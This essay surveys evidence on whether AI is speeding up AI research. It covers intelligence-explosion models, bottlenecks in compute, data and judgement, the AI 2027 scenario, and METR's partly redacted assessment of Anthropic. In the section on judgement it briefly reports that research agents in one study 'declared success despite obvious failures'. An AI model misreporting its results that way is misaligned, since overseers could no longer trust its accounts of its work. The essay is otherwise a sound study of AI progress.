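Progress in the simulation can't go on forever, because r falls steadily to zero as software approaches a ceiling. Starting from 1.2, r falls to 1 when software is a sixth of the way to the ceiling, and each doubling after that takes longer than the last. Davidson and Houlden put the ceiling between 10^6 and 10^16 times the training efficiency of the first AI that can do all the research. Reaching it would take 6 to 16 years at the recent pace.

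Their least certain input is the ceiling on how far software could improve. They estimate that a person learns with about 10^24 calculations in 30 years, and suppose that training the first fully automated researcher would take 10^28. People would then learn 10,000 times as efficiently as that AI, though they allow for anywhere from a hundred to a million times. They guess that the best possible software would learn between 10^4 and 10^10 times as efficiently as a person, partly because it could spend all its time on relevant material and its signals could travel faster than those in a brain. The largest past gain in training efficiency they cite is a hundredfold over three years. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom they also cite, doubt that an explosion would last beyond a tenfold gain.

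Allowing for the time needed to train new models hardly changed the results. In a version where AI gradually takes over the research, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose from 18% to 32%, but this version also used higher values for r and the ceiling. All versions assume that nobody stops to check that the new systems are safe. The equation also lets extra labour make up for scarce compute, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that an explosion would be impossible if labour were a poor substitute. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. The model gives good reason to think that several years of progress could fit into one, but only weak support for any particular probability.

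### Whether the loop is strong enough today

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress is already sustaining its own acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on the index than Claude Opus 4.7.

They take r to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have grown about threefold a year. Past models suggest that multiplying efficiency by e (about 2.72) adds 6.5 ECI points, so one point takes an efficiency gain of about 15% (1/6.5). With r at 1, that gain takes 15% more research effort, so the loop sustains itself if a model one point better raises research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic would have met this condition if Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

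To estimate how much a point has been worth in practice, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points less. At that time it was unclear whether AI sped up engineering at all. In 2026, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that they worked four times as fast with AI as without it. Spread over 16 points, that is a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 1.09, so each point added 9%. A gain of 15% per point would have multiplied research effort by 1.15^16, or about nine.

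Cunningham and colleagues point out that the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It describes how fast people work, but research effort rises less than that because it also depends on compute. A twofold uplift would come to only 4% per point.

The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues also list estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5-fold or tenfold a year. If research effort still grows threefold, 2.5-fold growth in efficiency makes r about 0.8 and raises the threshold to 18%, while tenfold growth makes r about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough. A gain of 4% would fall short in every case, so the loop is probably still too weak, but the fourfold uplift isn't enough to establish that.

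The gain per point may also have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each of those would have brought a gain of 19%. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. This suggests AI has become much more useful for research. It also means that research effort has been growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would make r lower.

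### The *AI 2027* scenario

*AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes such a loop at a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote an earlier forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like", in 2021. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader who missed the date could have taken the forecast for a slightly garbled history of the next four years. OpenAI later hired Kokotajlo, who left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write a sequel.

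The scenario divides the loop into stages. The first is a "superhuman coder", which programs as well as the best people but may have worse judgement about what to research. The scenario's supporting research estimates that it would make AI research go five times as fast. The next is a "superhuman AI researcher", which matches the best human researchers at everything they do. One method in the supporting research adds up the gains from smaller experiments, better priorities and less wasted compute, and gives a speed-up of 417 times for this stage.

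In this scenario, a "superintelligent AI researcher", far better than any person at AI research, arrives eight months after the superhuman coder. Five months later, AI surpasses people in every kind of intellectual work. Davidson and Houlden estimate that these 13 months contain about ten years of progress at the recent pace. Their own simulation gives roughly a 20% chance of faster progress than that.

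The scenario was faster than some of its authors expected, including Eli Lifland, whose median forecast for the superhuman coder was 2030. The AI Futures Project has since revised its forecasts in both directions. It now forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, defined as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April 2026, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. Some newspapers had earlier reported that the project was pushing its dates back. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says those articles contained substantial errors.

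The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) compares the scenario with events and finds that AI has progressed at 70% to 90% of the predicted speed. The authors think their chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was accurate. They also predicted that Chinese models would be about six months behind the best American ones, which still seems roughly right to them. But China has not merged its AI projects into one, which the scenario predicted would happen by mid-2026, and American companies are less secure than the scenario's OpenBrain. The authors are grading their own predictions, and the result depends on which ones they count and how they average them.

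*AI 2027* was most wrong about public attention to AI, which has not risen in the survey used to measure it. Uplift, which drives the loop, is also well behind the scenario, partly because the starting estimate was too high. *AI 2027* was written before METR published its trial in which AI slowed developers down, and the AI Futures Project now thinks its estimate of uplift in early 2025 was too optimistic.

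The August update forecasts when an automated coder will arrive by extrapolating uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift at leading AI companies is 2, that the gain above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. At that rate, the gain would grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in spring 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest a doubling time of about three and a half months, which would bring the date forward to late 2027. The surveys probably overstate uplift, but this affects the doubling time only if the degree of overstatement has changed over time.

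The project's forecasts now assume that companies go as fast as technically possible, with no government slowing them down. Even on that assumption, the newest member of the forecasting team gives only a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. The August update also lowered the estimated chance of very fast progress after that point, because the project's model now includes the time companies need to train each new system.

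## What could slow the research loop: computing power, data and judgement

Automated researchers still need chips to test their ideas and to train the next model, and data to train it on. They also need the judgement to pick ideas worth testing. If any of these stays scarce, extra AI labour adds less and less, and a self-sustaining research loop can weaken.

### Compute for experiments

Suppose a company has 100 researchers and enough chips for 100 experiments a week. AI then gives it the labour of 10,000 researchers, but no new chips. The extra labour might substitute for more chips, because researchers could spend longer on each design, use smaller models and drop weak ideas before testing them. But if only a large experiment can show whether an idea works, labour and compute are complements, and most of the new researchers will be waiting for chips.

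Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ percent. The two are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If both start out equally important, the usual formula is:

research effort = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

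C is experimental compute and L is labour, both set to 1 at the start. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With compute fixed, even unlimited labour then can't multiply research effort by more than 2^(−1/ρ). This ceiling is 2 if σ is 0.5, about 5 if σ is 0.7 and about 30 if σ is 0.83. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) works through the last case. A ceiling of 30 rules out endless acceleration, but many years' worth of progress could still happen in a single year.

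Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Over that period compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. The increase in use was large enough to give an estimate of 2.58, which implies that labour and compute are good substitutes.

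Whitfill and Wu then assumed instead that what matters is the number of experiments near the size of the best models, because researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful as those models grow. Each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though chips became cheaper. Under this assumption, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. If σ is below 1, an explosion with a fixed supply of chips would require improvements to become easier to find as algorithms get better. Human researchers could then set one off without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

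Neither estimate is reliable. Both rest on the same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The version with raw compute uses better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result. The version with large experiments has a worse problem because Whitfill and Wu had no records of research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This fixes the number of large experiments at the same value for every company and year, so the data can't show how companies respond when that number changes. The estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 implies a ratio closer to nine to one. A different constant ratio would not affect σ, but a changing one could.

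Past growth in compute and research labour is some evidence against a strict compute bottleneck. A commenter on Davidson's post pointed out that compute for AI experiments had grown about a hundred-million-fold in 13 years, while research labour had grown between a thousandfold and ten-thousandfold. If the two were strong complements, labour should have become the scarce input, and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on chips. Davidson accepted this as an argument against a bottleneck in raw compute. But he noted that the number of large experiments a company can run has changed much less, because training runs have grown too.

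The same commenter imagined a company with OpenAI's chips but staff who think ten times more slowly. If that company would make much slower progress than OpenAI, it would be a strange coincidence if faster thinking stopped helping at human speed. Davidson called this probably the strongest argument against the version with large experiments, though not a decisive one. Some experiments also have to run in sequence, so waiting for results can limit progress even when chips are plentiful.

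If σ is exactly 1, extra labour always helps, but its effect depends on labour's share of research spending. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill put compute's share at about two thirds. This cuts r, the return to research, to a third of its previous value and brings all their central estimates below 1. Davidson and Houlden gave labour a weight of a half in their simulation. If that weight is one third and their other middle values are unchanged, r falls from 1.2 to 0.8, so a modest change in this uncertain weight is enough to bring r below 1.

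Ho and Whitfill want to settle this by experiment. A company could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they achieve, or test how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. Only a few companies could afford the largest tests. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper versions, such as using AI agents in place of human staff. Companies could also ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If managers expected little from either alone but a lot from both together, that would suggest researchers and compute are complements.

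### Compute for training

Some improvements save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that such improvements may account for most of the gains in language-model training. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. It judged this kind of scale effect negligible.

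Gundlach and colleagues removed innovations from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most innovations changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains gives a 21.7-fold improvement over an older design, but the combined changes produced only a 7.9-fold improvement.

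They then compared the LSTM, a standard design for language models before 2017, with the Transformer, which replaced it. The Transformer needed about an eighth as much compute as the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth as much to reach a higher one. If this trend is extended to the training budgets of 2023, an early Transformer is 352 times as efficient as an LSTM. A better balance between model size and the amount of data multiplies that gain by 3.7, a factor that also depends on scale. Smaller improvements bring the total gain to 3,360-fold, with the two large changes making up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. For a training run about a millionth as large, the same decade of innovation gives only about a 20-fold gain.

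A company with a fixed stock of chips would miss out on such gains. Suppose a new design cuts the compute needed for training by a factor of 3 at today's scale and by a factor of 30 in a training run a hundred times larger. Without more chips, the company gets only the threefold saving. If the benefit at today's scale were too small to notice, its researchers might never discover the design.

Measured efficiency can also rise when nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of Transformers that share one improved design and use more compute each year. Their efficiency rises by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays constant at twice that of ordinary Transformers. Estimates of r start from measured growth in efficiency, so they may count gains that came from buying chips as the work of researchers. Davidson and Houlden's simulation already includes a reduction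 for losing access to larger computers, but the size of that reduction is a guess.

The figure of 352 is a long extrapolation, because the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The study also stops at 2023, before reinforcement learning brought large gains.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large training runs, but they explain it differently. Companies expected to have more chips every year, so they looked for algorithms that would suit larger computers and had little reason to look for ones that make the best use of a fixed amount of compute. A company that could not get more chips would have that reason, as would an AI system told to improve itself on fixed hardware. University researchers, who have little compute, already do some of this work. Nobody knows how many such algorithms remain to be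 found.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that larger computers may make new groups of algorithms worth trying. If an intelligence explosion began after another large increase in compute, there could be many untried ideas to work through. If so, past progress on fixed hardware is a poor guide to future progress, and the estimate of r could be too high or too low.

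### Data

Forecasters often call all AI progress that doesn't come from extra compute "algorithmic progress". Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that much of it comes from better training data. His example is Qwen3, which performs far better than Meta's older model Llama 2, although the two have almost the same design and training setup. Millidge attributes nearly all of the improvement to data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training data included vast numbers of artificial mathematics and programming problems, chosen to resemble the tasks used to test models.

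Such data can be expensive. According to Millidge, Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply it, each had revenues of about $1 billion in 2025. AI companies pay doctors and scientists to write questions and show their reasoning, and they build copies of popular websites where agents can practise. If every new skill needs this much preparation, better algorithms alone won't produce a sudden leap to superintelligence. Millidge wrote mainly from experience and gave no detailed evidence, but he suggested a test in which old and new model designs are trained on old and new data with the same compute.

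In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran roughly this test with public model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent.

The result supports Millidge for small models, but the balance between data and design may be different for large ones. Small models have little capacity, so they gain more from careful selection of data. Patel and Han also think that the main benefit of better designs was to make very large training runs possible, which their experiment could not measure. Most of their datasets were selected from the same collection of web pages, and the gains from better selection are limited. The experiment covered only the first stage of training, in which models learn from large amounts of text, but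 many recent gains have come from reinforcement learning.

A data bottleneck would slow the loop only if AI could not help to remove it. Patel and Han report researcher Ryan Greenblatt's reply that automated researchers could do much of the past work on data themselves, by training models on different selections and comparing the results. AI can also produce new material. An employee of a leading AI company told the workshop described by Toner and colleagues that he was using AI tools to make about a thousand practice environments for reinforcement learning, far more than he could have built alone. This works best where a computer can check the answers, so data may hold back AI research less than it holds back other uses of AI.

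### Judgement

Researchers have to choose worthwhile problems and notice when a result is wrong. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tested whether AI could do this without people by setting up six agents to produce machine-learning papers, from the first idea to the finished text. Three of the four attempts failed while the agents were running or evaluating the experiments. The fourth produced a paper that passed review at Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors.

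The agents fell back on habits from their training data, lost track of earlier work and departed from the plan when it became difficult. They also lacked knowledge of the field, designed weak experiments and declared success despite obvious failures. Four attempts are too few to estimate a failure rate, and models have improved a great deal since the paper came out in January 2026.

Later evidence is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Anthropic compared AI's research decisions with those of its human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. But in METR's November tests, AI models failed to design any useful new measure of AI ability. Comparing research decisions is also easier than finding an important question.

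METR also paid for agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars. Returns on human labour fell much more slowly, with each 1% gain costing roughly $2,500. The agents' results come from a single run, but they suggest that more computing can't always make up for a lack of new ideas.

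How much this slows research depends on what share of the work only people can do. By Amdahl's law, AI that did half of the tasks instantly would at most double research output, and AI that did 90% of them would raise it at most tenfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) assumes that extra work on one task can partly make up for less work on another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61. Under that assumption, the maximum increases are about sixfold and 370-fold.

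In this model, an explosion requires AI to automate more tasks and to use chips more efficiently. The same chips have to do more kinds of work as automation spreads, so they must supply much more labour. Tadepalli calculates a separate return to research for each requirement, and both must be above 1. The estimated return is 3.45 for the range of tasks AI can do (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations, and efficiency is the tighter limit in 80%.

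These results suggest that slow growth in efficiency is more likely to stop the loop than a lack of human judgement. But the estimate for tasks relies on METR's time horizons, which mostly measure well-specified work, so it may overstate how quickly AI is learning to judge research. The model also leaves out compute for experiments and training. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth produce an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fifth with the fastest. If the findings of Gundlach and colleagues apply to future research on fixed chips, the slower simulations are more realistic.

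### Growth spurts and narrow progress

AI will probably improve some parts of model training much faster than others. A computer can quickly check whether a change makes a model run faster, but testing a new architecture takes an expensive training run. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two parts, of which AI can improve only one. If the costs of the parts add up, overall efficiency A depends on the efficiency of each part:

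1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose a model learns by attempting problems. Generating the attempts takes 60 units of compute and updating the model takes 40. AI repeatedly halves the compute needed to generate attempts but can't reduce the compute needed for the updates.

| Halvings | Generating attempts | Updating the model | Total cost | Overall efficiency | Share of cost AI can reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
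| 0 | 60 | 40 | 100 | 1 | 60% |
| 1 | 30 | 40 | 70 | 1.43 | 43% |
| 2 | 15 | 40 | 55 | 1.82 | 27% |
| 3 | 7.5 | 40 | 47.5 | 2.11 | 16% |
| 4 | 3.75 | 40 | 43.75 | 2.29 | 9% |

At the start, making the first part 1% more efficient raises overall efficiency by 0.6%. After four halvings, the same improvement adds only 0.09%. The loop depends partly on this elasticity, so it weakens as the elasticity falls, and overall efficiency can never exceed 2.5 times its starting level. Progress picks up again if AI learns to improve the updates too. It would then come in spurts, and measurements taken during one could look like the start of an explosion.

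Acceleration could also stay confined to narrow capabilities, since the loop depends only on AI being good at finding better algorithms. Suppose a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency raises the rate of further improvement by 1.2%, enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but weakens the effect of later efficiency gains on broad capabilities by 0.3%. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, broad capabilities accelerate only if the first figure minus the second is above 1. Here the result is 0.9, so progress in broad capabilities slows down while AI research speeds up.

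One reason for such a gap is that AI may need many examples to learn a new job. Another is that experts in many fields learn by trial and error, with each experiment depending on the last. Toner and colleagues note that simulations already help with many robotics tasks and that automated laboratories have begun to appear in materials science, but it is unclear how many other fields could use these methods. The gap could close suddenly if an AI system working only on better algorithms discovered one that learns from very few examples, which would help it in almost every field.

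### What experts agreed and disagreed on

The participants in the July 2025 workshop included forecasters, policy specialists and researchers from leading AI companies. They broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and that governments and companies should prepare for one, but they disagreed widely about how likely it was. Most of those with strong views expected either rapid progress to AI far more capable than people in every field, or slower progress that would level off while AI was still worse than people in some important areas.

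Part of the dispute was about diminishing returns to research. Even if AI automates more of the work, each further gain in capability could require too many resources for progress to continue.

Toner and colleagues warn that new evidence may not settle the dispute, because each group can explain away results that seem to support the other. When AI models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard in mid-2025, some participants could see this as a sign of limited intelligence, and others as a problem that better software would soon fix. The recent rise in the share of Anthropic's research work that AI completes can be disputed in the same way, since AI may have taken over the easiest tasks first.

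Some observations would be more informative than others:

- **New work for people.** If researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work, as in the "expanding pie" view, human judgement is probably still a bottleneck.
- **Who designs the experiments.** A company that gave most of its experimental compute to ideas from AI would be showing real trust in AI's judgement.
- **Hiring.** Replacing junior engineers while recruiting more scientists would suggest that a company expects to automate engineering soon, but not the choice of research directions. This sign could come late if AI takes over the work faster than companies change their staffing.
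- **The pace of algorithmic progress.** Companies can measure how much compute they need to reach a fixed level of performance. If that amount fell faster as AI did more of the research, automation would be speeding up progress and not just producing more code.
- **Learning from few examples.** If AI needed less and less data to learn unfamiliar work as AI research became more automated, progress would be more likely to spread beyond AI companies.

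Companies hold most of this information and publish only parts of it.

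## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, a small team from METR examined internal data at Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the team concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused most of the increase. No other outside study has had such close access to a leading company's research, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence before publication.

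### What METR found at Anthropic

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how METR spent 11 weeks reviewing benchmark scores, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The benchmark scores covered models that Anthropic had not released. METR did not ask to test those models itself, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

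The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores for Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

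Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers it reasonable to read Anthropic's released models alone as showing a single jump followed by a return to the old pace. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year, putting it about five months ahead, while Claude Opus 4.7 was only one point above the trend. The unreleased models continued the faster rise, so a lasting change is now more likely. But Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

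METR's overall judgement of "around twice" also draws on evidence that it could not publish. Not everyone on the team agreed, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. All these figures describe well-specified tasks, so open-ended work may have sped up less.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It thinks that factors other than AI mattered a good deal in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest reason for the faster pace. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Applying that share to the extra 0.9 in the index estimate gives about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

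Most of this speedup comes from AI helping people. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and now try far more of their ideas. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

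### What readers cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact any information that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could say that a redaction affected its conclusions, but not what information had been removed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, says the missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

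Readers can see the index estimate and how much it varies, but they can't check the 80% figure or why METR settled on "around twice". Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI, and some of the evidence METR used to choose between explanations is hidden. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding bears directly on whether compute or human judgement will slow that acceleration, but it is just as hard to assess because the analysis of particular bottlenecks is missing.

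METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between safety research and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped this check before METR reached a conclusion. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had offered one team member a job. That person declined, and a colleague without a conflict of interest reviewed the work.

Anthropic says the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. In November, a British House of Commons committee asked about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not supply the missing material. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

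### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates a factor of about ten, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. Such a speedup would achieve more than hiring ten times as many researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

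Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Training compute did not grow faster than before, so better algorithms must account for all of the acceleration in effective compute. If algorithms used to supply half of the growth, their contribution must triple for the total growth rate to double. If they used to supply two thirds, their contribution must increase by a factor of 2.5. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, since the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

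Cotra then assumes that labour and experimental compute are equally important, so the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Finding better algorithms 2 to 3 times as fast would therefore take 4 to 9 times the labour.

Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so uplift has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about ten, and warns that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

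The table repeats the calculation for several starting points. It assumes that AI caused all of the acceleration shown, that algorithms used to account for half of the growth, and that algorithmic efficiency used to triple every year. The last column also uses Davidson and Houlden's middle value of 0.25 for β, which measures how quickly improvements become harder to find.

| Overall pace of progress | Pace of algorithmic progress | Uplift needed at first | Uplift needed after six months |
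|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 3 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4 |
| 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 | 75 |

Cotra's figure of ten lies between the rows for 1.7 and 2, so it fits METR's central estimate reasonably well. But METR would not have been surprised by a pace of 1.3 or 3, which correspond to uplifts of 3 and 75. If β is 1, doubling the pace would take an uplift of 81 after six months, which nobody at Anthropic has reported.

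The result also depends on giving labour and compute equal weights. If labour had a weight of only a third, as in one of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress would take 27 times the labour, even before improvements became harder to find. If labour were a very poor substitute for compute, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, no amount of extra labour could triple the pace. Either the two substitute for each other better than that, or something besides AI-assisted labour caused part of the acceleration.

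Faster growth in experimental compute could explain some of the progress that Cotra's calculation attributes to AI uplift. The calculation assumes that experimental compute grew no faster than before, but METR's published finding is about training compute. If Anthropic had twice as much compute for experiments as its old trend implied, the uplift needed to explain its progress would be half as large.

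Cotra points out that staff reported an average uplift of about 12 from Anthropic's best internal model. The figure comes from informal emoji polls on Slack, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Employees were describing how fast they did their own work, and METR's survey of technical workers found that gains in speed are much larger than gains in value. The polls are consistent with Cotra's estimate but add little support to it.

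### Uplift per point on the capability index

An uplift of ten implies about the same increase per point as the fourfold figure that Cunningham and colleagues used, because Anthropic's models had also improved by more points. At 1.9 times the old trend of 13.6 points a year, they would have gained about 26 points between October 2025 and October 2026. If uplift rose from 1 to 10 over the same year, each point multiplied it by 10^(1/26), an increase of about 9%, as in the earlier calculation.

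| Assumed rise in uplift | Points gained | Uplift added per point | Research effort added per point, if labour counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 4, the earlier calculation | 16 | 9% | 4% |
| From 1 to 10, October 2025 to October 2026 | 26 | 9% | 5% |
| From 2 to 10, in the last six months of that period | 13 | 13% | 6% |

All three results are below the rough 15% threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. The new rows are calculated as if a point on Anthropic's index equals a point on Epoch AI's, and the starting uplifts are guesses. If uplift was already above 1 in October 2025, each point added less than the second row shows.

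Feedback too weak to sustain acceleration by itself can still speed up progress a great deal. Suppose that staff and chips keep growing at a steady rate, and that the feedback has a fraction f of the strength needed to sustain acceleration. In the equation used earlier, algorithmic progress then settles at 1/(1 − f) times its pace without feedback. If research effort rises by 5% per point, f is about a third and progress is about 1.5 times as fast. At 9% per point, progress is 2.5 times as fast. The pace of progress could therefore double and still level off.

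However, the loop may be getting stronger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, that each recent point must have added more uplift than earlier points did. The third row shows the same pattern.

### The companies' own figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the amount of code each of the company's engineers merged was roughly constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. It was 2.5 times the earlier level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Benzinga (2026) reported that by August, Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code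 that went into Anthropic's products and internal systems.

Kwa estimated how much the extra code increases research output. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, AI helps only with code, and research output is the product of code and other work, each raised to the power of its share of time. Eight times as much code then multiplies research output by 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

The result hardly depends on how well code substitutes for other work. If it substitutes poorly, researchers spend less time coding as coding gets faster, and use the time saved for other work. An eightfold rise in code then means that output per hour of coding rose more than eightfold. If code substitutes well, researchers spend more of their time coding, so a smaller gain per hour can explain the same output.

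| Elasticity of substitution | Code per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

Kwa also considered a case in which AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code, which gives an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7. His central estimate is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

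The weakest assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, developers allowed to use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. Correcting for a middle value of 1.8 would lower Kwa's estimate to about 2. Researchers may also write code of little value, or write more because they enjoy it. One commenter on Kwa's analysis described testing more product ideas at lower cost but finding good ones about as often as before. Kwa replies that AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the old level, so wordier code can't explain much of the later rise to eight times.

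The staff surveys are also hard to interpret. Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity uplift from AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that this figure is very unlikely to be right if it means that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI and have its staff work four times as fast. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey because its sample was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

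In April, Anthropic said that AI's contribution was "well short of" doubling its overall progress. Kwa thinks this is consistent with his estimate, because overall progress also depends on compute. He cites Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that the speed of research is proportional to labour raised to the power of 0.55. On that assumption, an uplift of 2.83 would make research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling its speed would take an uplift of 3.5.

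Kwa's central estimate for spring is also consistent with the table based on Cotra's method, where an uplift of 2.6 corresponds to an overall pace of 1.3. If AI had raised the pace to 1.7 by October, most of the acceleration happened within about six months.

OpenAI's evidence is weaker. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced internal goals of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028. These goals describe types of worker, so even meeting them on time would not show how much faster the company's research had become. The hundredfold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute used for coding models shows heavy adoption, but a share can rise that much from a tiny base. The compute agents use is also an input to research, so it doesn't measure what they achieve.

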